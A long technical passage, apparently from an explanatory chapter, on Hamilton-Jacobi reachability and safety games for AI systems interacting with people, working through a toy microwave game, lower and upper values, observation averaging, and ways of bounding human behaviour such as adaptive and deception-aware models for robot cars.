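After k passes, Vₖ(z) is the lowest margin over the next k steps when both sides play optimally. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the same recursion to a fixed number of steps, beginning with V = ℓ at the last one. For the version of the microwave game in which the child may ignore the instruction and no adult is at home, the passes look like this:

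| Pass | S | U | C | H | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The danger at X lowers the values at U and C on the first pass and at S on the second. A third pass changes nothing. A pass can never raise a value, and every value must be one of the margins in the game, so the process has to stop if the game is finite. In the first version of the game, C correctly stays at its starting value of 2.

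Engineers sometimes start from an earlier solution instead of from ℓ. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) does this when new data change the assumed limits on a disturbance, because reusing the earlier solution generally reduces the number of passes needed. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) proves that the result is never above the true value, but warns that it can get stuck below it. Both outcomes occur at state C, where a starting value of 10 drops to 2 on the first pass but a starting value of −100 stays at −100. Discounting, which gives later margins less weight, also gives a single solution, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, though it alters the equation slightly.

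### What the sign and the size mean

A state is safe if V is 0 or more and unsafe if V is negative, because failure requires a margin below 0. In continuous time, Hirsch and colleagues instead put ℓ = 0 inside the failure set. They show that some states with a value of exactly 0 are then safe and others unsafe, unless the disturbance satisfies a convexity condition, but they add that this should not be an immediate concern for practitioners.

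V has the same units as ℓ. For the car, V is in metres, and −36 means the car would need 36 more metres to stop. For a shopping assistant, V would be in dollars. The microwave game has no units, so a value of 2 doesn't mean the child is twice as safe as with a value of 1.

The equation only compares margins, so in the microwave game V is always one of the numbers in the margin column. Raising the margin of H from 3 to 300 would not change any sign or decision. But changing the order of the margins can change what the AI does. If R had a margin of 2.5 instead of 1, V(S) in the first version would be 2.5 and the AI would send every child to an adult, which is also safe but probably not what the designer wanted.

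Sometimes the size of the value has no meaning. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a robot safeguard that takes its constraints in ordinary language. A model that can interpret images judges whether a scene violates the constraint, and the system turns the model's answer into a fixed negative or positive number. If the microwave game used −1 for X and 1 for everything else, V(S) would be 1 in both the first and second versions. In the first version, the specific instruction and the referral to an adult would have the same value.

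A negative value means that, for every policy the AI could follow, some allowable behaviour leads to failure. It is not a probability, so V(U) is −1 whether half of all children would pick the metal bowl or only one in a million would, so long as the choice is allowable. Failure may not happen, since a child at U who takes the glass bowl moves straight to H, where the value is 3. A positive value does not cover behaviour that the designer has excluded. In the first version, if a child ignored the instruction at C, the value would drop from 2 to −1 in a single step.

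The safe set also changes with the assumptions, as the three versions show:

| Version | V(C) | V(S) | Best choice at S | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child follows the instruction or asks again | 2 | 2 | C | S, C, R, H |
| The child may ignore the instruction | −1 | 1 | R | S, R, H |
| The same, with no adult at home | −1 | −1 | None is safe | H |

Under any fixed assumptions, though, the safe set is as large as it can be. If a set of states contains no failures and the AI can always remain in it, then remaining there is a safe policy. V is therefore at least 0 at every state in that set, so the whole set lies inside the safe set. Derajić calls the safe set "maximal" for this reason. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a related result for systems that involve chance. From any state outside the largest such set, no policy that acts only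 on the current state can stay safe for all time with probability 1.

This makes it easier to show that a state is safe than to show that it is unsafe. One policy that works is enough to prove that V is at least 0, even if a better policy exists. In the second version of the game, always sending children to an adult is such a policy, so S is safe. Proving that V is negative requires ruling out every policy the AI could follow.

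### What the optimal policy does when V is negative

At each state, the optimal policy takes the action whose worst outcome has the highest value. The Isaacs equation implies that the value of that outcome is at least V(z). So the value never falls while the AI follows this policy and the human's actions are allowable. This is also true when V is negative. An AI that starts from a state with value −1 can guarantee that the margin never goes below −1, but it can't guarantee that it will stay out of the failure set.

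This lower limit is useful if the margins inside the failure set reflect how bad the failure is, as they do for the car. At a value of −36 metres a crash is certain, but the optimal policy still brakes as hard as possible, so the car hits the queue at about 21 metres per second instead of 32. In the microwave game, X is the only failure and it ends the game, so the AI has no further harm to limit. A designer could instead give sparks a margin of −1 and a fire a margin of −10, and let the AI speak after the sparks start but before the fire. The optimal policy would then be to tell the child to switch the microwave off.

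When the margins don't distinguish between failures, an optimal policy can make absurd choices. For example, in the version with no adult at home, the AI could have another option at S, called M, which is to tell the child to use the metal bowl. M leads straight to X. U, C and M all have a value of −1, so an optimal policy may choose any of them, including M, which makes harm certain.

*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) studies this problem in games on graphs. It notes that the classical theory treats all strategies as equivalent once a player can't force a win. But a player who keeps trying may still win, because the opponent in the model often stands for something that is random or even cooperative in practice, and the model may give it more options than it really has.

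Faella considers two main ways to choose in such positions. One is to assume that the opponent moves at random, with every option equally likely, and maximise the chance of winning. The other, which Faella prefers, is to discard every *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The strategies that are not dominated are *admissible*. Faella proves that a strategy is admissible exactly when, from every position it reaches, it wins if a win can be guaranteed and otherwise could still win with the opponent's help if that is possible.

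Dominance rules out M, because U protects a child who picks the glass bowl and M protects nobody. It doesn't decide between U and C, because a contrary child might pick glass after vague advice and metal after a specific instruction, and would be safer with U. Assuming the child chooses at random doesn't decide between them either, because the chance of a safe outcome is one half at both. At C the child is equally likely to pick glass, pick metal or ask again, and asking again only repeats the draw.

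Children who have been told to use a microwave-safe bowl are more likely to use one. That fact should settle the matter, but both rules leave it out. Including it would require predicting what people tend to do, and the game was designed to work without such predictions.

Playing for the best worst case can also conflict with playing for the best chance of success. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), on constructing controllers automatically, separates methods that do as well as possible in a worst-case environment from methods that improve the odds in a friendly one. If the failure that can follow C had a margin of −2 instead of −1, the optimal policy would choose M, which harms every child, over C, which harms only those who ignore the instruction. Relying on goodwill is also risky. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) gives an example of an admissible strategy that is too optimistic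 about the opponent. A designer can limit both problems by using the worst-case policy wherever V is at least 0 and considering likelihoods only where no policy can guarantee safety.

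## Who moves first, and what each side can see

Only one player has a choice at each state of the microwave game, so the order of play doesn't matter there. It did matter for the robot and the cyclist on the narrow path, who had to swerve at the same instant. A delivery robot and a nurse who meet in a hospital corridor are in the same position, since they collide if both take the window side or both take the door side. The margin is 1 if they get past each other and −1 if they collide:

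| | Nurse takes window side | Nurse takes door side |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes window side | −1 | 1 |
| Robot takes door side | 1 | −1 |

The robot can guarantee only −1 if it commits first, but 1 if the nurse does. The corridor is therefore safe if the robot moves second, but not if it moves first.

### Lower and upper values

Write Q(a, d) for the value of the state that follows when the AI takes action a and the human takes action d. Game theorists define two values:

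lower value = max over a, min over d, of Q(a, d)

upper value = min over d, max over a, of Q(a, d)

The lower value applies when the AI commits first, and the upper value applies when the human does. In the corridor, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1.

The lower value can never exceed the upper value. Let a* be the AI's best action when it goes first, and d* the human's best action when the human goes first. Then

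min over d of Q(a*, d) ≤ Q(a*, d*) ≤ max over a of Q(a, d*).

The left-hand side is the lower value and the right-hand side the upper value. The first inequality holds because the minimum of a set of numbers can't be larger than any of them, and the second because the maximum can't be smaller than any of them. If the two values are equal, neither player gains by seeing the other's action first.

The Isaacs equation has the maximum outside the minimum, so V is a lower value, and at each step the human responds to the AI's current action. This is compatible with Bajcsy and Fisac's definition, in which the human's policy depends only on z, if the AI's policy always gives the same action at the same z. Their definition takes the minimum over human policies after the AI's policy is chosen, so an adversary who knows such a policy also knows its action at each z.

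The names "lower value" and "upper value" swap when the robot minimises a cost instead of maximising a margin. Wang and colleagues have the robot maximise a margin, so the value when it commits first is the lower value. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* has the robot minimise a cost, so the same case gives the upper value. If a collision in the corridor has a cost of 1 and a clean pass has a cost of −1, a robot that goes first faces a cost of 1, which is the larger of the two values. Comparing papers therefore requires checking who responds to whom, because the name alone doesn't show it.

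### When the order makes no difference

Isaacs gave a condition under which the order stops mattering in continuous time. Write g(z, a, d) for the rate at which the state changes, and p for a list of slopes that tells how fast V rises with each component of the state. Then p · g is the rate at which V changes. In a safety game, Isaacs's condition requires that

max over a, min over d, of p · g(z, a, d) = min over d, max over a, of p · g(z, a, d)

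for every state z and every p. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, notes that games of pursuit satisfy it automatically, because the pursuer's controls move only the pursuer and the evader's move only the evader. The rate is then a sum of one term for each player, and each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does. A guide by the CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, works through an example with two vehicles, in which each one's turning and acceleration appear in separate terms.

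The condition can fail when the two actions interact. Suppose an AI steers a car while the driver chooses between forward and reverse. Turning the wheel left swings the front of the car left in forward gear and right in reverse, so the AI needs to know the gear to turn the front away from an obstacle. If the AI has to choose first, the best it can do is keep the wheel straight.

The robot and the nurse each control only their own movement, so the corridor would meet the condition if both could change course at any instant. Suppose they start directly opposite each other, can sidestep at up to half a metre per second, and choose a sideways speed once a second. A nurse who sees the robot's choice can copy it and stay in its path. Ignoring the walls, a robot that sees the nurse's choice can get half a metre out of line in the first second and keep at least that distance afterwards. If they choose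 ten times a second, the robot can guarantee a distance of only 5 centimetres. As the steps shrink further, the advantage of moving second disappears, and the nurse can block the robot whichever of them chooses first.

Isaacs's condition alone doesn't always establish that the outcome is the same whichever side reacts to the other. *Escaping two moving sensing disks* (Rubio and Ruiz, 2026) studies two pursuers who try to keep a faster evader within range of their sensors. The condition holds in this game, but the standard theorem also needs a regular boundary around the states that end the game, which Rubio and Ruiz had not verified. They instead proved directly that, for each starting position, the escape time is the same whether the pursuers react to the evader or the evader reacts to the pursuers.

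### Why the human gets to respond

In a conversation, the person reads the AI's reply before acting on it, so letting the human move second is realistic. In traffic, people and machines act at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues still give the adversary the advantage, because their method marks unsafe states and they would rather mark too many than too few. Since the lower value never exceeds the upper value, a state whose lower value is at least 0 is safe in either order.

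Players can't take turns in continuous time, because no moment comes next. Mathematicians get round this with *non-anticipative strategies*. Such a strategy is a rule that takes the AI's entire course of action, u, and returns an entire course of action for the human, δ(u). It has to meet one restriction:

if u₁ and u₂ are the same up to time t, then δ(u₁) and δ(u₂) are the same up to time t.

Suppose the robot will go straight for two seconds and then swerve to either the window side or the door side. The human has to behave identically in both cases for the first two seconds. They can respond the instant the robot swerves, but they can't move to the correct side in advance.

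Bernhard credits the idea to several mathematicians, including Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton, who wrote *The Existence of Value in Differential Games* (1972). Bardi recounts in *PDEs for differential games* (2016) that Evans and Souganidis used Elliott and Kalton's definition in 1984 to connect these games to the continuous-time Isaacs equation. They showed that the value solves the equation in the "viscosity" sense, which allows for kinks where the value has no slope. Before that, mathematicians had several rival definitions of the value of a game and did not know whether they agreed. According to Bernhard, the definitions agree for a large class of games that satisfy Isaacs's condition.

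*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) uses the lower value, though its formula looks like the upper value because the minimum over δ is outside the maximum over u. Here δ is the human's rule for reacting to the robot, so the human still has the advantage. In the corridor, one such rule is "take whichever side the robot takes". Against this rule the robot gets −1 on either side, which is the lower value.

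In the formal game, the human first chooses a rule for responding to the AI, and the AI then chooses its course, as *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) explains. The AI therefore knows how the human would react to anything it might do, which no real system knows. Mitchell and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting value is still never higher than the value for players who see only the current state, so the analysis doesn't miss states that are unsafe in that more realistic game. *Asymptotic Perron's method and simple Markov Strategies in stochastic games and control* (2014) favours a more direct formulation, in which the first player bases its action on the state and the second bases its action on both the state and the first player's current action.

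Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the method can be too pessimistic about facts that are unknown but fixed. If a drone faces a steady wind of unknown direction, the analysis treats the wind as part of the adversary, so it allows for a wind that changes direction to oppose every correction the drone makes.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

An AI also needs to be able to act on what it sees later. Suppose the nurse now chooses a side one step before the robot has to, and then stays there. The policy "wait, then take the free side" is safe and has a value of 1. A robot that has to fix both of its steps in advance has no safe option, because the nurse may choose whichever side it planned to take. Its best plan has a value of −1.

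A fixed plan is a policy that ignores what happens, so the best plan can never beat the best policy. Any state that is safe with a fixed plan is also safe with a policy, but a planner that considers only fixed plans may reject states that a policy could keep safe. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* uses this more cautious approach. Its robot commits to a whole sequence of actions and the imagined human chooses the worst sequence in reply, so the human in effect sees the robot's future actions. Even a robot that replans at every step will judge the corridor unsafe at the start if it rates each plan as though it will never change it.

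The human gains nothing by reacting once the AI's policy is fixed. Bernhard states this result as Berkovitz's lemma. If nothing is left to chance, a given AI policy and way of reacting produce one sequence of human actions, and a human who played that sequence from the start would get the same outcome. Someone testing a finished policy therefore only has to search sequences of human actions, not ways of reacting.

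In some games, one side doesn't need to react to the other. The evader that Rubio and Ruiz study can escape as early as possible, or arbitrarily close to it, by running straight and turning at most once, at a time set in advance. The pursuers do have to react, and when the evader is on the line through both of them, they even need to see which way it is heading, because no fixed choice of directions works against everything it might do.

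### What a coin flip can do

The robot in the original corridor could also toss a coin to choose its side. Game theorists call such a random choice a *mixed strategy*. If the nurse can't see the result before choosing, they collide with probability ½ whatever the nurse does, and the average margin rises from −1 to 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game, the best average result is the same whichever player moves first, if both can randomise and neither sees the other's draw. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) uses mixed strategies in continuous-time games where Isaacs's condition fails, and *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs condition* (2014) does the same for games where players also have private information.

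These results are about averages and don't guarantee safety. A coin flip gives the robot even odds of avoiding a collision in each meeting, so the chance that it avoids a collision in all of ten meetings is 1 in 1,024. Randomising also can't make an unsafe state safe, because if a policy were safe however the coin landed, the AI could skip the toss and always act as if it had landed heads. If the nurse can see which way the robot turns and respond in time, as the Isaacs equation assumes, the coin doesn't even improve the average.

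### Averaging over observations

With the coin flip, the average margin is 0, which would pass the test "V is at least 0" even though half the meetings end in a collision. The equation that Bajcsy and Fisac use has the same problem, because it averages over what the AI observes next, o:

V(z) = max over a, min over d, of min{ ℓ(z), average over o of V(z′) }.

Their definition of safety, however, requires that z never enter the failure set. The average can be well above 0 even when some observations lead to states from which the AI can't guarantee safety.

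Suppose a chatbot tells a child to start heating a plate and looks up the plate's material at the same time. With probability 0.9 it learns that the plate is suitable, and the value is 1. With probability 0.1 it learns that the plate has a metal rim, but too late to stop the child, and the value is −1. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the current margin is at least 0.8, the equation gives this action a value of 0.8 and treats it as safe, even though one case in ten is lost. With these values, the average falls below 0 only when more than half the cases are lost.

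Averaging also makes the size of the margins matter, so making a good outcome even better can let a dangerous action pass as safe:

| Possible next values | Average | Worst case | Chance of avoiding a lost state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.9, −1 with probability 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | 90% |
| 100 with probability 0.01, −1 with probability 0.99 | 0.01 | −1 | 1% |
| 1 with probability 0.999, −10,000 with probability 0.001 | −9.001 | −10,000 | 99.9% |

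The averaging rule accepts the second action, which loses 99 times in 100, and rejects the third, which loses once in 1,000. A designer could make the rule stricter by giving failures very large negative margins, but would then have to choose how large, as with penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning.

One repair is to take the worst case over observations as well:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a, min over d, min over o in O(z, a, d), of V(z′) }.

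Here O(z, a, d) is the set of observations that the designer treats as possible after those actions. This matches the definition of safety again and rejects all three actions in the table. It still rewards asking questions, provided the AI can cope with every answer. If the chatbot asks about the plate before the child heats anything, it can approve a suitable plate or tell the child to use another one, so both answers lead to safe states. Choosing O is difficult because if it includes every false reading that a faulty sensor could produce, the AI may have hardly any safe states left.

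The other repair is to accept a probabilistic guarantee and calculate the probability directly. Let R(z) be the highest probability of avoiding failure forever that the AI can guarantee against any allowable human behaviour. R is 0 in the failure set, and elsewhere

R(z) = max over a, min over d, of the average over o of R(z′).

Averaging is correct here because R is a probability. If the suitable plate is certainly safe and the adversary can always cause harm with the metal-rimmed one, the chatbot's action has R = 0.9. This meets the standard R ≥ 1 − δ if the designer accepts a failure rate δ of 10%, but not if the limit is 1%. The guarantee still holds whatever the human does, and only the observations are random.

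A designer can also combine the two repairs by ignoring the least likely observations and guarding against all the others. But the ignored risks add up. Leaving out 0.5% of observations at each of 20 messages can mean a risk of nearly 10% over the conversation.

The worst-case repair suits an AI that can handle every plausible observation, while the probabilistic repair needs reliable probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a camera misreads a scene, but they have no comparable figures for what a web search will return or whether a user will describe a plate correctly. If an observation depends on what people say, assigning it a probability means forecasting human behaviour, which the game is designed to avoid. Treating such statements as part of the human's actions is safer, especially since a person may mislead the AI deliberately.

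Bajcsy and Fisac expect AI systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. They reason that learned models are approximate, so even the worst-case equation would not give a strict guarantee if the AI's model of how z changes were wrong.

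## Which human behaviours to guard against

A safety guarantee covers only the human actions in D(z), so the designer has to decide which actions to include. A larger set covers more of what people might do, but it leaves fewer situations in which the AI can guarantee safety.

### Why a larger set can only lower the value

Allowing the child one more action lowered V in the microwave game. To see why a larger set can never raise it, compare two allowable sets, D(z) and D′(z), where D′(z) contains everything in D(z) at every information state and possibly more. Fix any policy for the AI. The adversary can still use every policy it had under D and may now have worse ones, so the lowest margin it can force stays the same or falls. This is true for each AI policy, so the highest margin that any AI policy can guarantee also stays the same or falls:

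if D(z) ⊆ D′(z) for every z, then V under D′ ≤ V under D.

The safe set for D′ therefore lies inside the safe set for D, and a policy that is safe against D′ is also safe against D.

The gap a car needs to keep depends on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the follower can brake at 6 metres per second squared without delay, so it needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If the leader brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap equal to the difference between their stopping distances.

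| What the leader may do | Leader's shortest stopping distance | Gap the follower needs | V at a gap of 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop instantly | 0 m | 33.3 m | −13.3 m |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 25 m | 8.3 m | 11.7 m |
| Brake at up to 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | None | 20 m |

The cars and their speeds are the same in every row. Only the designer's assumption about the driver in front changes, so a gap of 20 metres is unsafe in the first row and safe in the other two.

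An assumed limit that is too high makes the follower leave more room than it needs, while one that is too low can let it crash under a policy that was certified as safe. Suppose the designer assumes a limit of 8 metres per second squared, and the follower keeps the minimum gap for that limit, 8.3 metres. If the leader actually brakes at 10, the follower needs 13.3 metres to stay safe, so it hits the leader at nearly 8 metres per second.

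### Everything physically possible

The simplest bound includes every action a person or vehicle is capable of. The designer needs only the physical limits, such as maximum braking and steering, and uses the same set of actions in every situation. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, the designer assumes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

A system can guard against everything people are physically able to do. If the assumed physical limits are correct, this covers anything a real person could do, but the system may be unable to do its job. On a two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line too late for anybody to react, so a car that guarded against this could never drive past oncoming traffic. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because physics puts hardly any limit on what people type or on what they do after reading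 a reply.

### Rules of responsible conduct

Drivers could swerve into oncoming traffic, but rarely do, because they don't want to crash. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) use this observation in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* to limit the human behaviours their robot car must guard against. The car is safe as long as the human driver behaves responsibly in a specific sense. They call this property *safety modulo fault*.

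The analysis rests on three assumptions about the human driver. First, the driver gives top priority to avoiding an accident. Second, the driver allows for the possibility that the robot will make one particular cautious move, such as braking gradually in a straight line. Third, if the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding an accident, they take some action from a *backup set*, such as braking at or above a certain rate while steering within certain limits.

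D(z) depends on how dangerous the situation is. While the driver has a way to stay safe, D(z) contains every action that preserves one. Once they have none, it contains only the backup actions. The designer therefore has to predict only what people do in an emergency, not how they drive in general.

The robot can use any controller for ordinary driving. Before each action, a program works out where both cars could end up if the robot takes that action and then brakes, while the driver does anything in the backup set. The program deliberately overestimates this region. The robot takes the action only if the region contains no collisions and both cars are at rest by the end. Otherwise it brakes. Inala and colleagues prove that a robot starting from such a state of rest stays safe forever with any driver who meets the assumptions. They add that they use "fault" only to mark the cases outside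 the guarantee, not to blame the driver. The designer remains responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy.

These rules describe how people should act, and people don't always act that way. A driver looking at a phone doesn't brake. Inala and colleagues tested their method in simulation on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. They made the backup actions as aggressive as they could while keeping the robot safe in every run with simulated drivers. Then 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard. They were told to put safety first but to try to reach their goal before the robot. Some of these runs ended in collisions, and a slower hand-designed planner was somewhat safer. More cautious settings could have prevented the collisions, but the robot hadn't appeared to need them in tests with simulated drivers.

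### Actions above a probability threshold

Instead of writing rules, a designer can take a model that predicts human behaviour and exclude whatever the model considers unlikely. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, did this for a robot crossing a room in which a person is walking. The robot assumes that the person is heading for one of two goals and keeps a probability for each. For each goal, the model gives a distribution over walking directions, centred on the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Weighting the two distributions by the current probabilities of the goals gives P(d | z), the likelihood of each direction d. The allowable set is then

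D(z) = all d for which P(d | z) ≥ η,

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The method then treats all the directions in the set alike, however far above the threshold they are. Each predicted step also updates the probabilities of the two goals, so the set changes along the predicted path. The result is the region the person might reach, and the robot plans a route around it. The method forecasts positions and doesn't solve a game, but a game can use the same kind of set as D(z).

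Bansal and colleagues tested the method with a person who walked straight ahead to a point midway between the two goals, a behaviour the model had left out. A standard predictor, which calculates a probability for each future position, gave too little weight to the positions straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The threshold method counted walking straight ahead as likely enough to guard against, and the robot went around the person. The team confirmed the result with a real robot and a human participant.

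The difference arises because probabilities shrink when they multiply. If someone takes ten actions in a row that each have a probability of 0.3, the sequence has a probability of about six in a million, and a predictor that discards unlikely sequences would drop it. A threshold of 0.2 on each action would keep it. The model therefore only has to put the actions that this person is likely to take above the threshold, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

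Setting the threshold too high can reinforce a mistaken initial belief about the person's goal. In one case, the robot began with a probability of 0.8 for the first goal. With a high threshold, the set contained only directions towards that goal. Each predicted step towards it raised that probability further, so the forecast never included the person walking to the second goal. With a threshold of 0.1, the forecast included both goals.

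A probability threshold for single actions also fails when there are very many possible actions. If a person could send any of 10,000 messages, each with probability 0.0001, a threshold of 0.001 would exclude every message. For conversation, a designer would have to group messages by meaning before applying the threshold, or choose a set of messages with a high total probability.

### Bounds that widen when the model stops fitting

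A fixed threshold works only while the predictive model is roughly right. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) designed a bound on the behaviours a robot car guards against, which widens when the other driver stops behaving as the model predicts.

Their model assumes that drivers want to travel near the speed limit, move smoothly, stay on their path, make progress and avoid collisions. The team estimated the weight of each aim from recorded driving. It also assumes that a driver takes one of two roles, either leading, in the expectation that the robot will adapt, or following, by adapting to the robot. A driver chooses a course of action u, which is a sequence of acceleration and steering, with probability

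P(u) proportional to e^(βR(u)),

where R(u) is how well the course serves the driver's aims, and β measures how closely the driver fits the model. Take two courses whose scores differ by 1. With β = 20, the better course is about 485 million times as likely as the other. With β = 1 it is 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 0.1 only 1.1 times, so almost any driving becomes plausible.

At each step, the robot compares the last two seconds of the driver's behaviour with the predictions for both roles and for these three values of β, and updates the probability of each combination. It then averages the predictions and discards the courses with a probability of 0.001 or less. The strongest acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining courses become the limits of D(z), and the robot looks up the solution of the safety game that the team computed in advance for those limits. When the driver's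 behaviour doesn't fit the model, low values of β become more probable, the robot discards fewer courses, and the limits widen towards what the car can physically do.

In simulated tests, the robot merged into a roundabout and changed lanes on a highway. A safety controller took over whenever the other car reached the edge of the unsafe region. These are the shares of time steps in which it was in control:

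| Other driver | Roundabout, all possible actions | Roundabout, adaptive bound | Highway, all possible actions | Highway, adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 9.2% |
| Fits it with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Distracted, holds the same controls | 42.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

As Tian and colleagues had intended, the adaptive bound left the robot much freer with drivers who fitted the model and made almost no difference with the distracted driver. None of these tests produced a collision, but each covered only 20 interactions, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

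The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When the robot couldn't lower β, and so always relied on the model, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. When the model assumed that drivers ignore the robot, the safety controller was active in 24.7% of time steps, even with drivers who did respond to the robot. That is about as often as with no predictive model, because drivers who made room for the robot seemed to be behaving unpredictably.

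Tian and colleagues then replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars, labelling one car in each pair as the robot. They measured the size of the region each method marked as unsafe and how often the real drivers entered it. Both figures were much lower for the adaptive bound than for the bound that includes all possible actions. They also computed an unsafe region with hindsight, using only the strongest controls that the other driver used in the next two seconds. Avoiding even this region would have required more caution than real drivers showed. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to how they turn predictions into limits, which assumes that a driver could use the strongest predicted control at any moment, and partly to the game, which assumes that the driver uses it to cause a collision. The replay shows that the adaptive bound is closer to how people drive, but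 not that it would have prevented an accident, since the recorded cars couldn't respond to the method.

An adaptive bound widens only after the person has done something unexpected. If a driver follows the model for a minute and then suddenly brakes, the bound will not have widened yet, and that one action can be enough to cause a crash.

### What leaving behaviours out costs

Suppose that a person does something outside D(z) with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that they stay inside the set for 100 steps is

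0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A bound that is right 99% of the time at each step is therefore wrong at some point in nearly two-thirds of such interactions. For the assumption to hold throughout 90% of them, the error rate would have to be about 0.1% per step.

The 37% is only a minimum for safety, because many of the excluded actions would do no harm. It also depends on each action having an independent 1% chance of falling outside the set. If the same 1% came from one person in 100 who always acts outside the set, the assumption about behaviour would hold throughout for 99% of people and fail immediately for the rest. The overall figure would be much higher, but the same people, perhaps children or people who misread the language the system uses, would go unprotected every time.

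### When the person can mislead the AI

Setting D(z) by inference lets the adversary cause harm in a new way, by influencing what the AI infers. Bansal and colleagues calculated how much a person's behaviour can slow the inference down. In their example, a robot starts 90% sure that a person moves in random directions, but the person actually walks nearly straight. If the person walks exactly straight, the robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth. If the person walks 15 degrees off that course, the least likely direction that the threshold allows, the robot needs 11.2 seconds.

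Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deception Game* that earlier methods, including the adaptive bound for robot cars, ignored such changes in the AI's beliefs. These methods update D(z) during the interaction, but each time they solve the game as if the bound will never change again. This can make a robot too cautious, because it ignores what it will soon learn, or too confident, because the person may still do something that the robot's current beliefs exclude.

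Their solution is to make the robot's beliefs part of the state. In their main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and the Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. The state is z = (x, b), where x contains the positions and speeds and b(θ) is the probability that the car assigns to type θ. The allowable set is

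D(z) = every action open to some type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold the designer sets.

This formula depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that before the person takes an action, the car already assigns a probability of ε or more to at least one type capable of that action. If ε is 0, the car guards against every type all the time.

The rule for updating b is part of the game, so the analysis accounts for how beliefs will change. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the car puts the probability of a Segway rider at 0.1. The adversary can't yet use the Segway's speed. It first has to make moves that are possible for both types but more likely for a Segway rider. If each such move is twice as likely for a Segway rider, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.18 after one move and 0.31 after two. The adversary can then use the Segway's full speed, but the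 car has had two steps to prepare. The Isaacs equation is the same as before, with this z and D(z), except that Hu and colleagues also require the car to reach a target and let the adversary choose any sensor errors within limits.

The person and the car now both act partly to affect the car's information about the person. In one simulation, the person switched between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider for more than four seconds to hide which they were. The car then turned left, and the person's response revealed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian couldn't get back across fast enough to block it, the car turned right and passed in front of them.

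Hu and colleagues compared this policy with three others. The first relies on the car's best guess about the person's type. The second drops types that are currently unlikely, even though they may become likely again. The third guards against every type at all times. They ran 1,000 trials in a simplified version of the road crossing that they could solve almost exactly. The Deception Game policy had no collisions and took 4.7 seconds on average. Guarding against every type was equally safe but took 6.3 seconds. The policy that relied on the best guess took 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of trials, and the one that dropped unlikely types failed in 3.1%.

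In the full version, the car also didn't know which of nine places the person was heading for, and the team could only approximate the solutions with reinforcement learning. The failure rates over 1,000 trials were:

| The person's behaviour | Trusts best guess | Drops unlikely types | Guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the assumed bounds | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
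| Deceptive, not limited to the bounds | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Tries to cause a crash, ignores the car's beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Heads for a goal, with some errors | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The policy that guards against every type had some surprisingly high failure rates. An exact solution would never fail from a starting point it classed as safe, so these failures must have come from approximation errors or unsafe starting points. Partly because it was so cautious, the policy also crashed or failed to cross within 10 seconds in more than half of the trials with each kind of person.

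The second row shows how much the Deception Game policy's safety depends on the inference hypothesis. When the adversary no longer had to respect the hypothesis, the policy's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. In the simplified version, the failure rate rose from zero to 3.3% under a milder violation, in which people took actions from types that the car considered only 5% likely. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the inference on a large dataset. That dataset would need to include people whose behaviour is hard to interpret, since they are the most likely to violate the hypothesis.

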